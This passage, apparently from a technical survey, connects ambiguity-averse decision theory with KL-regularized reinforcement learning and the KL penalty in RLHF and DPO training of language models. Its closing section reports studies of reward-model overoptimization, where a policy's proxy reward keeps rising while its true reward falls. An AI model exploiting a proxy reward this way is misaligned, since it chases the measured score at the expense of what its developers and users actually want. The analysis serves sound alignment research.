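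A value of $\theta$ measured from small bets may not apply to large ones. However large the prize, a bet on the unknown urn is never worth more than $\theta\log 2$, which is about 1.7 when $\theta = 2.5$. Someone with this $\theta$ mildly prefers the known urn at small stakes. But if the prize has a utility of 100, they value the bet on the known urn at 50 and the bet on the unknown urn at 1.7, which is hard to believe. It seems safer to measure $\theta$ at stakes close to those of the decision being studied.

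Experimenters often ask subjects for many choices and pay for one at random, which can also distort the estimate. A subject can hedge by betting on red in one choice and black in another, and so appear not to mind ambiguity, which would make $\theta$ look infinite. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combine their choices in this way.

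### Caution that ignores how well off a person is

Every variational preference, including the multiplier rule with a fixed $\theta$, is translation invariant and therefore implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion. The premium for avoiding ambiguity stays the same when an act's utility rises by the same amount in every state.

Xue (2018), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, gives an example of what this excludes. One option pays $100+t$ dollars or $t$ dollars, and the probability of the higher payment is somewhere between 40% and 60%. The other pays $45+t$ dollars for certain. A risk-neutral maxmin decision maker always chooses the certain payment, since the worst expected payment from the first option is $40+t$. But some people might choose the certain payment when $t$ is 0 and the first option when $t$ is 1,000.

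Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, looked for this kind of change in the laboratory. They recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded eight who repeatedly chose clearly inferior options, leaving 70 for the analysis. Subjects could win 30 euros by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 5 red balls, 5 black balls, and 10 that were yellow or green in unknown proportion. For each bet, the experimenters found the known chance of winning 30 euros that the subject considered as good as the bet.

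Suppose a subject bets on yellow, and then red becomes a winning colour too. The chance of winning rises by 25 percentage points, whatever the number of yellow balls. If black also wins, it rises by 50 points in total. Under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the known chance of winning that the subject considers as good as the bet should rise by the same amounts. In four such comparisons, it rose by 2 to 4 points more on average, so subjects became less averse to ambiguity as their guaranteed chance of winning increased.

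The average effect is small enough that it could come from how people misjudge known probabilities. Baillon and Placido therefore also classified each subject, treating deviations of up to 5% as constant aversion.

| How ambiguity aversion changed with the guaranteed chance | All 70 subjects | The 29 ambiguity-averse subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Decreased | 31 | 15 |
| Stayed constant | 29 | 10 |
| Increased | 10 | 4 |

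Constant aversion thus describes many subjects fairly well and about as many others poorly. The sample was small. Subjects were also paid for only one randomly selected choice, so hedging across choices may have hidden some of their aversion.

The multiplier rule's prediction that caution rises with the scale of a plan's returns did worse. Xue shows that the rule is equivalent to a weighted average of the best and worst possible returns, with weights that depend on the plan. For plan A at $\theta = 20$, the worst return has a reference probability of 10% at every scale, but its weight is 14% at half stakes, 20% at full stakes, 36% at double stakes and 85% at ten times the stakes.

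Baillon and Placido tested the effect of scale by adding or removing balls that could not win, which multiplies the chance of winning by a known factor. In all six comparisons, subjects tended to be less cautious at larger scale. Of the 70 subjects, 34 became less cautious, 10 became more cautious and 26 stayed about the same.

These results do not rule out the multiplier rule for the 26 subjects. On average, subjects would give up about 2 percentage points of known probability to avoid an urn with only yellow and green balls. If they considered every possible number of yellow balls equally likely, this premium implies a $\theta$ of about 1.7, where the prize has utility 1. With that $\theta$, halving the chance of winning should leave the equivalent chance only half a percentage point above half its former level, a deviation small enough to have counted as constant aversion. But the rule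 cannot account for the 34 subjects who moved the other way.

König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023), in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, also found behaviour that conflicts with weak certainty independence, an axiom that all variational preferences satisfy. They call for models in which the attitude to ambiguity depends on the chances of winning.

All of this concerns changes in utility, and changes in wealth can have a different effect. For a risk-averse person, a fixed sum of money adds less utility as wealth grows, so the same bet has smaller stakes in utility. Halving the stakes reduces the multiplier premium to about a quarter of its size. A person with a constant $\theta$ may therefore become less cautious about the same money bet as they get richer, even though their ambiguity aversion is constant in utility.

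### Letting caution fall

To allow for decreasing aversion in utility itself, Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, lets the opponent's cost depend on how well the decision maker is doing:

$$V(f) = \min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)],\,p\big) \Big\}.$$

The opponent's penalty for choosing a given distribution stays the same or rises as the decision maker's expected utility increases. If the penalty does not depend on expected utility, the rule is an ordinary variational preference.

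In Xue's version of Ellsberg's urn, 33 of 100 balls are red and the other 67 are black or yellow. A winning bet pays 100 dollars on top of a guaranteed $t$ dollars. By symmetry, the reference probability of black is 33.5%, slightly higher than red's 33%. A risk-neutral person with a fixed $\theta$ makes the same choice for every $t$. Xue's rule also allows someone to bet on red when $t$ is low and on black when it is high. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) goes further by letting the penalty vary with the act. One of its examples is a multiplier decision maker with an outside option.

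Second-order expected utility can also describe decreasing aversion with a suitable $\varphi$, such as the logarithm. Suppose a bet on Urn I adds 1 or 0 to a guaranteed utility. Under the logarithm, the premium for the known urn is 0.086 when the guaranteed utility is 1, and 0.012 when it is 10. Under the multiplier rule with $\theta = 1$, it is 0.12 in both cases. The logarithmic rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, but by Strzalecki's theorem it does not correspond to any fixed cost function. A decision maker whose caution falls as guaranteed utility rises can therefore satisfy the sure-thing principle, but only without a fixed penalty.

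The laboratory evidence is not a strong reason for a designer to give up the fixed penalty, because a system that chooses under doubt about its reward need not share people's attitudes. Constant aversion also has a practical advantage. Adding the same constant to every return under every candidate reward doesn't change which policies are good, and with a fixed $\theta$ it doesn't change the system's choices either. With decreasing aversion, that arbitrary constant could make the system bolder.

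## 2005 to 2022: KL-regularized reinforcement learning as robustness to changed rewards

While economists were working out what follows from charging an imagined opponent for KL divergence, researchers in control and machine learning began to charge the agent. Their agent has a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which might be its own previous policy or one that picks actions at random. For a single decision, it chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximize

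$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Researchers first used this penalty for reasons unrelated to doubt about the reward. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, trace it to Fleming (1977), Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2006), who used it because it makes some difficult control problems linear and therefore easy to solve. In 2010, Peters and colleagues used it to limit how much information a robot loses when it updates its policy. Ortega and Lee were interested in bounded rationality, where agents have limited capacity to plan. Such an agent starts from its reference policy and improves it, but runs out of resources before it reaches the best one. To an outside observer, it seems to be maximizing the penalized objective.

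Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting unpredictably by adding $\beta H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the entropy of the policy. With $n$ actions, the entropy equals $\log n$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. This objective therefore differs from the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference policy only by the constant $\beta\log n$, and both have the same best policy.

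### The solution

The proof of the exponential formula for multiplier preferences also solves this problem, with the signs reversed. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Solving for $r(a)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

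The last term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the value otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and its value is $\beta\log Z$.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The agent then chooses the better action 99% of the time if $\beta = 0.2$, 73% if $\beta = 1$ and 55% if $\beta = 5$.

For a series of decisions, the agent replaces $r(a)$ with $Q(s,a)$, the current reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The value of a situation $s$ is then

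$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\,|\,s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

### A soft maximum instead of a soft minimum

This looks almost the same as the exponential formula for multiplier preferences, but the agent now does the tilting, and it tilts towards good outcomes.

| | Multiplier preferences | KL-regularized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the probabilities | The opponent, over states | The agent, over its own actions |
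| Value | $-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^{-u/\theta}]$ | $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ |
| Weight approaches zero | Lowest payoff | Highest reward |
| Weight grows without limit | Mean under $q$ | Mean under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Correction to the mean at a high weight | Subtract $\mathrm{Var}/2\theta$ | Add $\mathrm{Var}/2\beta$ |
| Payoffs of 1 and 0, equal odds, weight 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

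Ortega and Lee treat both as one formula. Replacing $\beta$ with a negative number, $-\theta$, turns the right-hand column into the left-hand one.

The value of a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn at $\theta = 1$ was 0.38, with the draw deciding the payoff. In the right-hand column the agent decides the payoff, so it can do better than even odds and benefits from a wider spread of rewards.

If part of the spread in rewards comes from errors, the agent shifts towards overrated actions, which is incautious. Suppose every action is really worth 0, but the estimated rewards under the reference policy follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent then expects a reward of $1/\beta$, which is 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 10$, but it receives 0 in both cases. A higher KL coefficient $\beta$ narrows this gap only by keeping the agent closer to the reference policy.

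### The reference policy as an implicit reward

The KL penalty splits into two parts, so that we can write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + \beta H(\pi).$$

An agent with a KL penalty therefore behaves exactly like a maximum-entropy agent whose reward has an extra term, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, which favours actions that are more likely under the reference policy.

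Suppose the reference policy picks the first of two actions 99% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the second action needs a reward 4.6 higher than the first before the agent will choose it equally often. If the reference policy never picks an action, the extra term is minus infinity and no finite reward can make the agent choose it. (A state with zero reference probability was likewise out of reach for the opponent in multiplier preferences.)

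A designer who picks a reference policy for convenience has therefore also chosen part of the reward. If the reference policy has a bad habit, the agent's effective reward favours that habit, and does so more strongly as $\beta$ increases. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell how much of its behaviour comes from $r$ and how much from $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same problem arose with candidate rewards, where an observer could not distinguish a low reference probability from a different zero point.

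### From a penalty on the policy to a set of rewards

The connection with robustness comes from a second way of writing the penalty. Imagine an opponent who, once the agent has chosen its policy, lowers the reward of each action $a$ by an amount $d(a)$. A negative $d(a)$ raises the reward. The opponent may use any $d$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

For every policy $\pi$, the worst the opponent can do is then exactly the penalized objective:

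$$\min_d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - d] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive this using convex duality, the same tool used to derive the formula for variational preferences from their axioms. There is a short direct proof for a finite number of actions.

1. For any $d$, let $Z_d = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{d/\beta}]$, and define a policy $p_d(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{d(a)/\beta}/Z_d$. Taking logarithms gives
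$$d(a) = \beta\log\frac{p_d(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z_d.$$

2. Averaging over the agent's own policy gives
$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_d) + \beta\log Z_d.$$

3. The second term can only reduce the total. So can the third, because the opponent must keep $Z_d$ at or below 1. The average loss is therefore at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

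4. The opponent reaches this limit with $d(a) = \beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$, which makes $p_d$ equal to $\pi$ and $Z_d$ equal to 1. (If the agent never takes some action, the opponent gets as close as it likes by raising that action's reward without limit.)

The opponent thus lowers the reward for actions that the agent chooses more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for actions that the agent chooses less often.

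The condition on $d$ depends only on $\beta$ and the reference policy, so the opponent chooses from the same set of rewards whatever the agent does. A KL-regularized agent therefore maximizes its worst-case return over a fixed set of reward functions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule has the same structure, with a set of distributions in place of the set of rewards. The gradual penalty on the policy is equivalent to a hard boundary around the reference reward, and the opponent can choose any reward inside that boundary without penalty, however implausible it is.

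(There is also a version with no boundary, in which the opponent may use any $d$ but pays $\beta(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{d/\beta}] - 1)$. It gives the same value for every policy.)

The second step of the proof also covers rewards outside the set. For any $d$ at all,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-d] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log Z_d.$$

Inside the set, $\log Z_d$ is zero or negative, so the penalized value is a guaranteed minimum. Outside it, the guarantee weakens by $\beta\log Z_d$.

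### Two actions

With rewards of 1 and 0 again, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy picks the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. The opponent responds by lowering the first reward by $\log(0.73/0.5)$, or 0.38, and raising the second by 0.62. Both actions are then worth 0.62, which is also the penalized value.

Other policies do worse against the opponent.

| Probability of the first action | Expected reward under $(1, 0)$ | Rewards the opponent chooses | Worst-case reward |
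|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.41 and 1.61 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.31 and as high as it likes | 0.31 |

Ortega and Lee proved that the opponent makes the agent's actions equally good when the agent follows the best policy. If one action were better than the rest, the agent could gain by choosing it more often.

Now suppose the first reward is 0.6 too high and the second is correct. This error lies outside the set, because $0.5\,e^{0.6} + 0.5\,e^0$ is about 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1. The opponent can never lower one reward without raising the other. To lower the first by 0.6, it must raise the second by at least 1.73.

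With true rewards of 0.4 and 0, the agent's expected reward is 0.29, less than half of the 0.62 guaranteed for rewards inside the set. The weaker guarantee is $0.62 - \log 1.41$, or 0.28. An agent with no penalty would always pick the first action and get 0.4, so the penalty lowers the expected reward here.

The opponent must keep each $d(a)$ at or below $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. At $\beta = 1$, this limit is 0.69 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time and 4.6 for one that it takes 1% of the time. The agent therefore guards against much larger changes to the rewards for unusual actions. This makes sense if the designer learned the reward from data on the reference policy's behaviour, since that data would contain little evidence about other behaviour.

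The opponent also can't reduce the expected reward of the reference policy. (Because the exponential function is convex, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{d/\beta}] \le 1$ implies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d] \le 0$.) However high $\beta$ is, the agent assumes that the reference policy is at least as good as the reference reward implies. A designer who uses a KL penalty to protect against a wrong reward is relying on that assumption. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it becomes the only restriction on the opponent, and the agent's safest choice is to copy the reference policy.

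### How the robust reading developed

Ortega and Lee were the first of these researchers to describe the opponent, which they did for a single decision. They used the version in which the opponent incurs an exponential penalty, and noted that the method also works for other penalties on the agent. With no penalty on the agent, the opponent cannot change the rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, extended the idea to sequences of decisions. They asked why maximum-entropy methods work well in practice even though they maximize the wrong objective, and they found the three usual explanations unconvincing. The first is that randomness helps the agent explore, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many papers train a random policy only to evaluate a deterministic version of it. The second is that the method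 is a form of probabilistic inference, but maximizing the likelihood directly would make the agent seek risk. The third is that entropy makes the optimization problem smoother, but this does not explain why the solution to a smoother problem should be good for the original one.

Their own answer was uncertainty about the reward, either in the game against an opponent who changes the rewards or in a hidden task that the agent attempts repeatedly until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 80% and in the right jar with probability 20%. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. The policy that minimizes the expected number of attempts chooses each jar with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it holds the cookie, so it picks the left jar two thirds of the time and the right jar one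 third. It needs 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 for an agent that picks the jars evenly or in proportion to their chances. The same policy is the best maximum-entropy policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability.

But the second answer depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembered looking in the left jar would try the right one next and need only 1.2 attempts on average.

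Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, generalized the game to any concave objective, including ones for imitating an expert without any reward at all. They proved that the penalized agent's policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the opponent's final reward, which has the form

$$r^*(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

That is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because under a reward of this form the values of later situations cancel and every policy has the same return. In the two-action example, both final rewards are 0.62, so any policy is optimal for them.

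In 2021, Derman, Geist and Mannor worked in the opposite direction, starting from the set of rewards that a designer wants protection against and deriving the penalty from it. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the 2021 paper's set for the KL penalty has a separate limit for each action. In the two-action example, the agent's best policy would be robust to any rewards of at least 0.62 for both actions. The worst case is the same, but this set is smaller and changes with the policy. Derman and colleagues also showed that a penalty on the value function protects against changes in how the environment responds to actions.

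#### The missing constant

Brekelmans and colleagues brought these results together and corrected two odd conclusions from earlier work. Eysenbach and Levine had analysed the entropy bonus instead of the KL divergence from a uniform policy. In their main example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and the best policy at $\beta = 1$ again picks the first 73% of the time. The opponent then sets both rewards to 2.31, higher than either original, because with an entropy bonus it can only raise rewards.

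Eysenbach and Levine repeated this analysis in a second paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They concluded that the method is not robust for the reward it is trained on and, in an appendix, that more entropy makes a policy robust to fewer rewards. Both conclusions come from the constant $\beta\log n$. The agent receives an entropy bonus of this size for acting at random, so the guarantee is too high by the same amount, and the excess grows with $\beta$.

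If we subtract the constant, the opponent's rewards in the example are both 1.62 and the set includes the original rewards of 2 and 1. A higher $\beta$ now makes the set larger. To lower one reward by 0.6, the opponent would have to raise the other by 1.73 at $\beta = 1$, but by only 0.64 at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the opponent could not lower either reward by 0.6. Subtracting the constant does not change the agent's policy.

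At a higher $\beta$, the agent is robust to a larger set of rewards, but only because it is guaranteed less. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, its guaranteed reward falls from 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.51 at $\beta = 10$, barely more than the 0.5 it would get from acting at random.

#### Other penalties

Replacing the KL penalty on the agent with another convex penalty changes the shape of the set of rewards the opponent can choose from. Variational preferences make a similar replacement, but in the penalty on the opponent. Brekelmans and colleagues work through the alpha-divergences, a family that includes the Gini penalty $G$, which produces mean-variance preferences when applied to the opponent.

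They give an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference policy and a coefficient of 0.1. With the Gini penalty, the agent always chooses the first action. That action is still better after the opponent changes the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, so the agent has no reason to mix. With the KL penalty and the same coefficient, it would choose the first action about 95% of the time. An agent with a KL penalty gives some probability to every action that the reference policy takes, whereas other penalties may let that probability fall to zero.

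### What the experiments tested

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine ran a maximum-entropy agent on ten problems with five actions each and scored it under the worst reward in the set their theory defines. Its score converged to the best possible worst-case score. Fictitious play, an older method for solving games, failed unless it was also given the rewards of actions it had not chosen.

The 2021 paper includes a similar test on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both did well on the original reward, but only the maximum-entropy agent did well on the worst-case reward. This was almost guaranteed, because the worst-case reward was $r - \log\pi$. Its expected value is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what a maximum-entropy agent tries to maximize. These tests confirm that the algorithms find the solution the theory predicts, but they do not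 show that real mistakes in a reward resemble the changes the opponent makes.

Another experiment in the 2021 paper used ten problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn candidate reward functions. The agent had to do well under whichever candidate was worst for it. Eysenbach and Levine looked for a single reward function whose robust set contained all five candidates, then trained a maximum-entropy agent on it. The table gives the average worst-case reward of three methods as a share of the best possible.

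| Method | Share of the best worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy agent with a robust set around all five candidates | 0.91 |
| Choosing actions at random | 0.60 |
| Giving each action its lowest reward under any candidate, then picking the best | 0.56 |

The first method falls short of 1 because its set contains many rewards besides the five candidates. For example, suppose there are two actions and two candidates, one giving rewards of 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1. The best single reward for the method is then $-0.31$ for both actions. The agent correctly mixes the actions evenly, which earns 0.5 under either candidate, but the method guarantees only 0.38.

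Eysenbach and Levine also proved that for any set of rewards, there is some reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is the best robust policy for that set. The proof uses the reward $\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the robust policy, so the designer must already know $\pi$ to write the reward down. Ortega and Lee similarly note that for any policy one can construct an objective that it optimizes. The existence of a robust interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, unless the set of rewards contains the mistakes that the designer is likely to make.

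Husain and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained agents on an altered reward and measured their performance on the original. In a pendulum swing-up task, they added about 5 to every reward of $-5$ or lower, so that bad positions seemed less bad. In a simulated running task, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or lower. In both tasks, agents with some entropy regularization did better on the true reward than agents with none, but performance suffered when the entropy weight was too high (1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the runner).

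The theory does not explain this success, because the true reward was never higher than the training reward and often lower, and the opponent's set does not include errors of this kind. The penalty may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration during training. The agents with the most regularization also did not perform best, so a larger robust set does not necessarily mean better protection.

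#### Changes in the environment

In the 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine also tested agents in changed environments while keeping the reward the same. They trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. With small displacements, ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and at larger distances neither did. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary agent had learned only one.

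In a task where a robot had to push a puck to a goal, the agent trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped best when the experimenters knocked the puck aside mid-attempt. Adding random noise to an ordinary agent's actions is not an adequate substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, noise helped an ordinary agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into low-reward areas. The maximum-entropy agent acted with little randomness near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

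To guarantee performance on a reward $r$ in changed environments, the proof requires the agent to train on a pessimistic reward based on $\log r$, with a bonus for situations where the outcome is uncertain. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this reward is hard to compute in general.

### One mistake in many situations

In a series of decisions, the opponent's condition applies to each situation separately:

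$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\,|\,s)\,e^{d(s,a)/\beta} \le 1 \quad\text{for every } s.$$

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The opponent must offset every reduction with an increase for another action in the same square, but its changes in one square don't limit its changes in others. Against the best policy, the reduction $d(s,a)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the action's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds the value of the situation.

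Mistakes in a real reward function are rarely like this. If a designer forgets to penalize a cleaning robot for dirtying the carpet, the omission affects every situation where the robot is on the carpet, and may affect every action there equally. The opponent cannot reproduce this mistake at any $\beta$, because it can't lower the reward of every action in a situation at once. The KL penalty discourages the robot from going onto the carpet only to the extent that the reference policy avoids the actions that lead there.

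In other cases the opponent is too strong. Suppose an agent makes one decision in each of two situations. Action $a$ is worth 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, but the designer does not know which. Action $b$ is worth 0.4 in both.

| | $a$ both times | $b$ both times |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate reward: $a$ is worth 1, then 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second candidate reward: $a$ is worth 0, then 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
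| Opponent who picks a candidate afresh in each situation | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Choosing $a$ twice earns 1 whichever candidate is right. An agent that assumes a separate opponent in each situation chooses $b$ instead, because it guards against a combination of rewards that neither candidate allows. In the five-candidate experiment, the method that gave each action its lowest reward under any candidate also ignored which low rewards could occur together, and it did slightly worse than choosing at random.

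Treating the situations separately lets the agent work backwards from later situations to earlier ones with a Bellman equation, as it can with Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets of distributions. If a single unknown reward applies everywhere, the worst candidate reward depends on everything the agent does, so the agent can no longer solve each situation separately.

When the states are candidate rewards, the opponent in multiplier preferences can handle correlated mistakes because it shifts weight between whole reward functions. Its penalty depends on how probable each candidate is under $q$. A KL-regularized agent has no list of candidate rewards. The rewards it guards against depend only on the reference reward, the reference policy and $\beta$, so evidence that a particular mistake is likely changes how cautious the agent is only if the designer changes one of these three.

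## 2017 to 2026: the KL penalty in language-model training

The best-known use of the KL-regularized objective is in training language models, where the reward is in doubt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a model that can already answer questions and adjusts it towards the answers people prefer. Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from human preferences in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with a KL penalty, in 2019. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard version in three stages.

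1. Developers train a model to imitate good answers. This model becomes the reference policy.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The result is the proxy reward.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

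The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 means 73% of people prefer the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 means 95% do. Comparisons therefore give the reward a unit, which candidate rewards do not generally have. They leave its zero point undetermined, because adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no comparison.

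The unit makes it possible to judge the size of $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and 73% of people prefer the first. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces them in the ratio 73 to 27, matching people's preferences. At $\beta = 0.05$, it makes the first response 485 million times as likely as the second.

### What the penalty is for

Raheja and Pochhi give several reasons for the penalty, most of which have little to do with robustness. One is that it keeps responses varied. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response and ignores people with minority preferences. This would be a problem even if the proxy perfectly recorded what most people want.

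Another reason is to preserve what the model already knows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at $\beta = 0$ the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the loss of other abilities. Stable optimization is a third reason, but PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent policy. It does not limit the total distance from the original model, because the recent policy changes during training.

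Among the reasons for the KL penalty, the closest to robustness is that the proxy reward is most reliable on responses like those people compared, which usually came from the reference policy or a similar one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from reward errors.

The robust reading of KL regularization makes a more precise claim, that the agent maximizes its worst-case return over a fixed set of rewards. For this to protect anyone, the true reward has to be in the set. Let $d(y)$ be the proxy reward of a response minus its true reward. The condition is then

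$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

If the proxy is right on average over the reference policy's responses, $d$ has mean zero. Because the exponential function is convex, any error then makes the left side exceed 1. The true reward is therefore outside the set at every $\beta$, so the strict robustness claim does not cover an unbiased proxy that makes errors.

The weaker guarantee for rewards outside the set still applies. For any positive number $b$,

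$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] \;\le\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + b\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/b}\big].$$

If the errors are Gaussian under the reference policy, with mean zero and variance $v$, the last term is $v/2b$. With the $b$ that gives the tightest bound, the proxy overstates the policy's true reward by at most $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 1 unit of reward at a divergence of 2 nats and 2 units at 8 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore limits the overstatement, provided that large errors are rare enough under the reference policy.

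### Reading the reward off the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It inverts the solution of the KL-regularized problem to express the reward in terms of the policy.

1. Rearranging the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:
$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

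2. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If people chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the formula gives that choice the probability
$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

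3. Training adjusts $\pi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The policy is thus also a reward model, with an implied reward of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely has an implied reward of 0.23. In the robust reading, the opponent lowers the reward of each action by this same expression, so it would remove exactly the reward that DPO infers and leave $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response.

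The implied reward depends on the reference policy as much as on people's choices. Raheja and Pochhi note that this reward is undefined for responses with zero reference probability and unreliable for those with very little. They add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so the policy can drift during training. If the same response wins every recorded comparison between two responses, the fit keeps improving as the winner's probability grows relative to the loser's, so no finite ratio gives the best fit.

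### Proxy reward against gold reward

Tracking the true reward during training takes many more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

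The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold reward in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a/b = 3$, for example, the gold reward is highest at about 55 nats and is back where it started at about 400. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward held up for longer.

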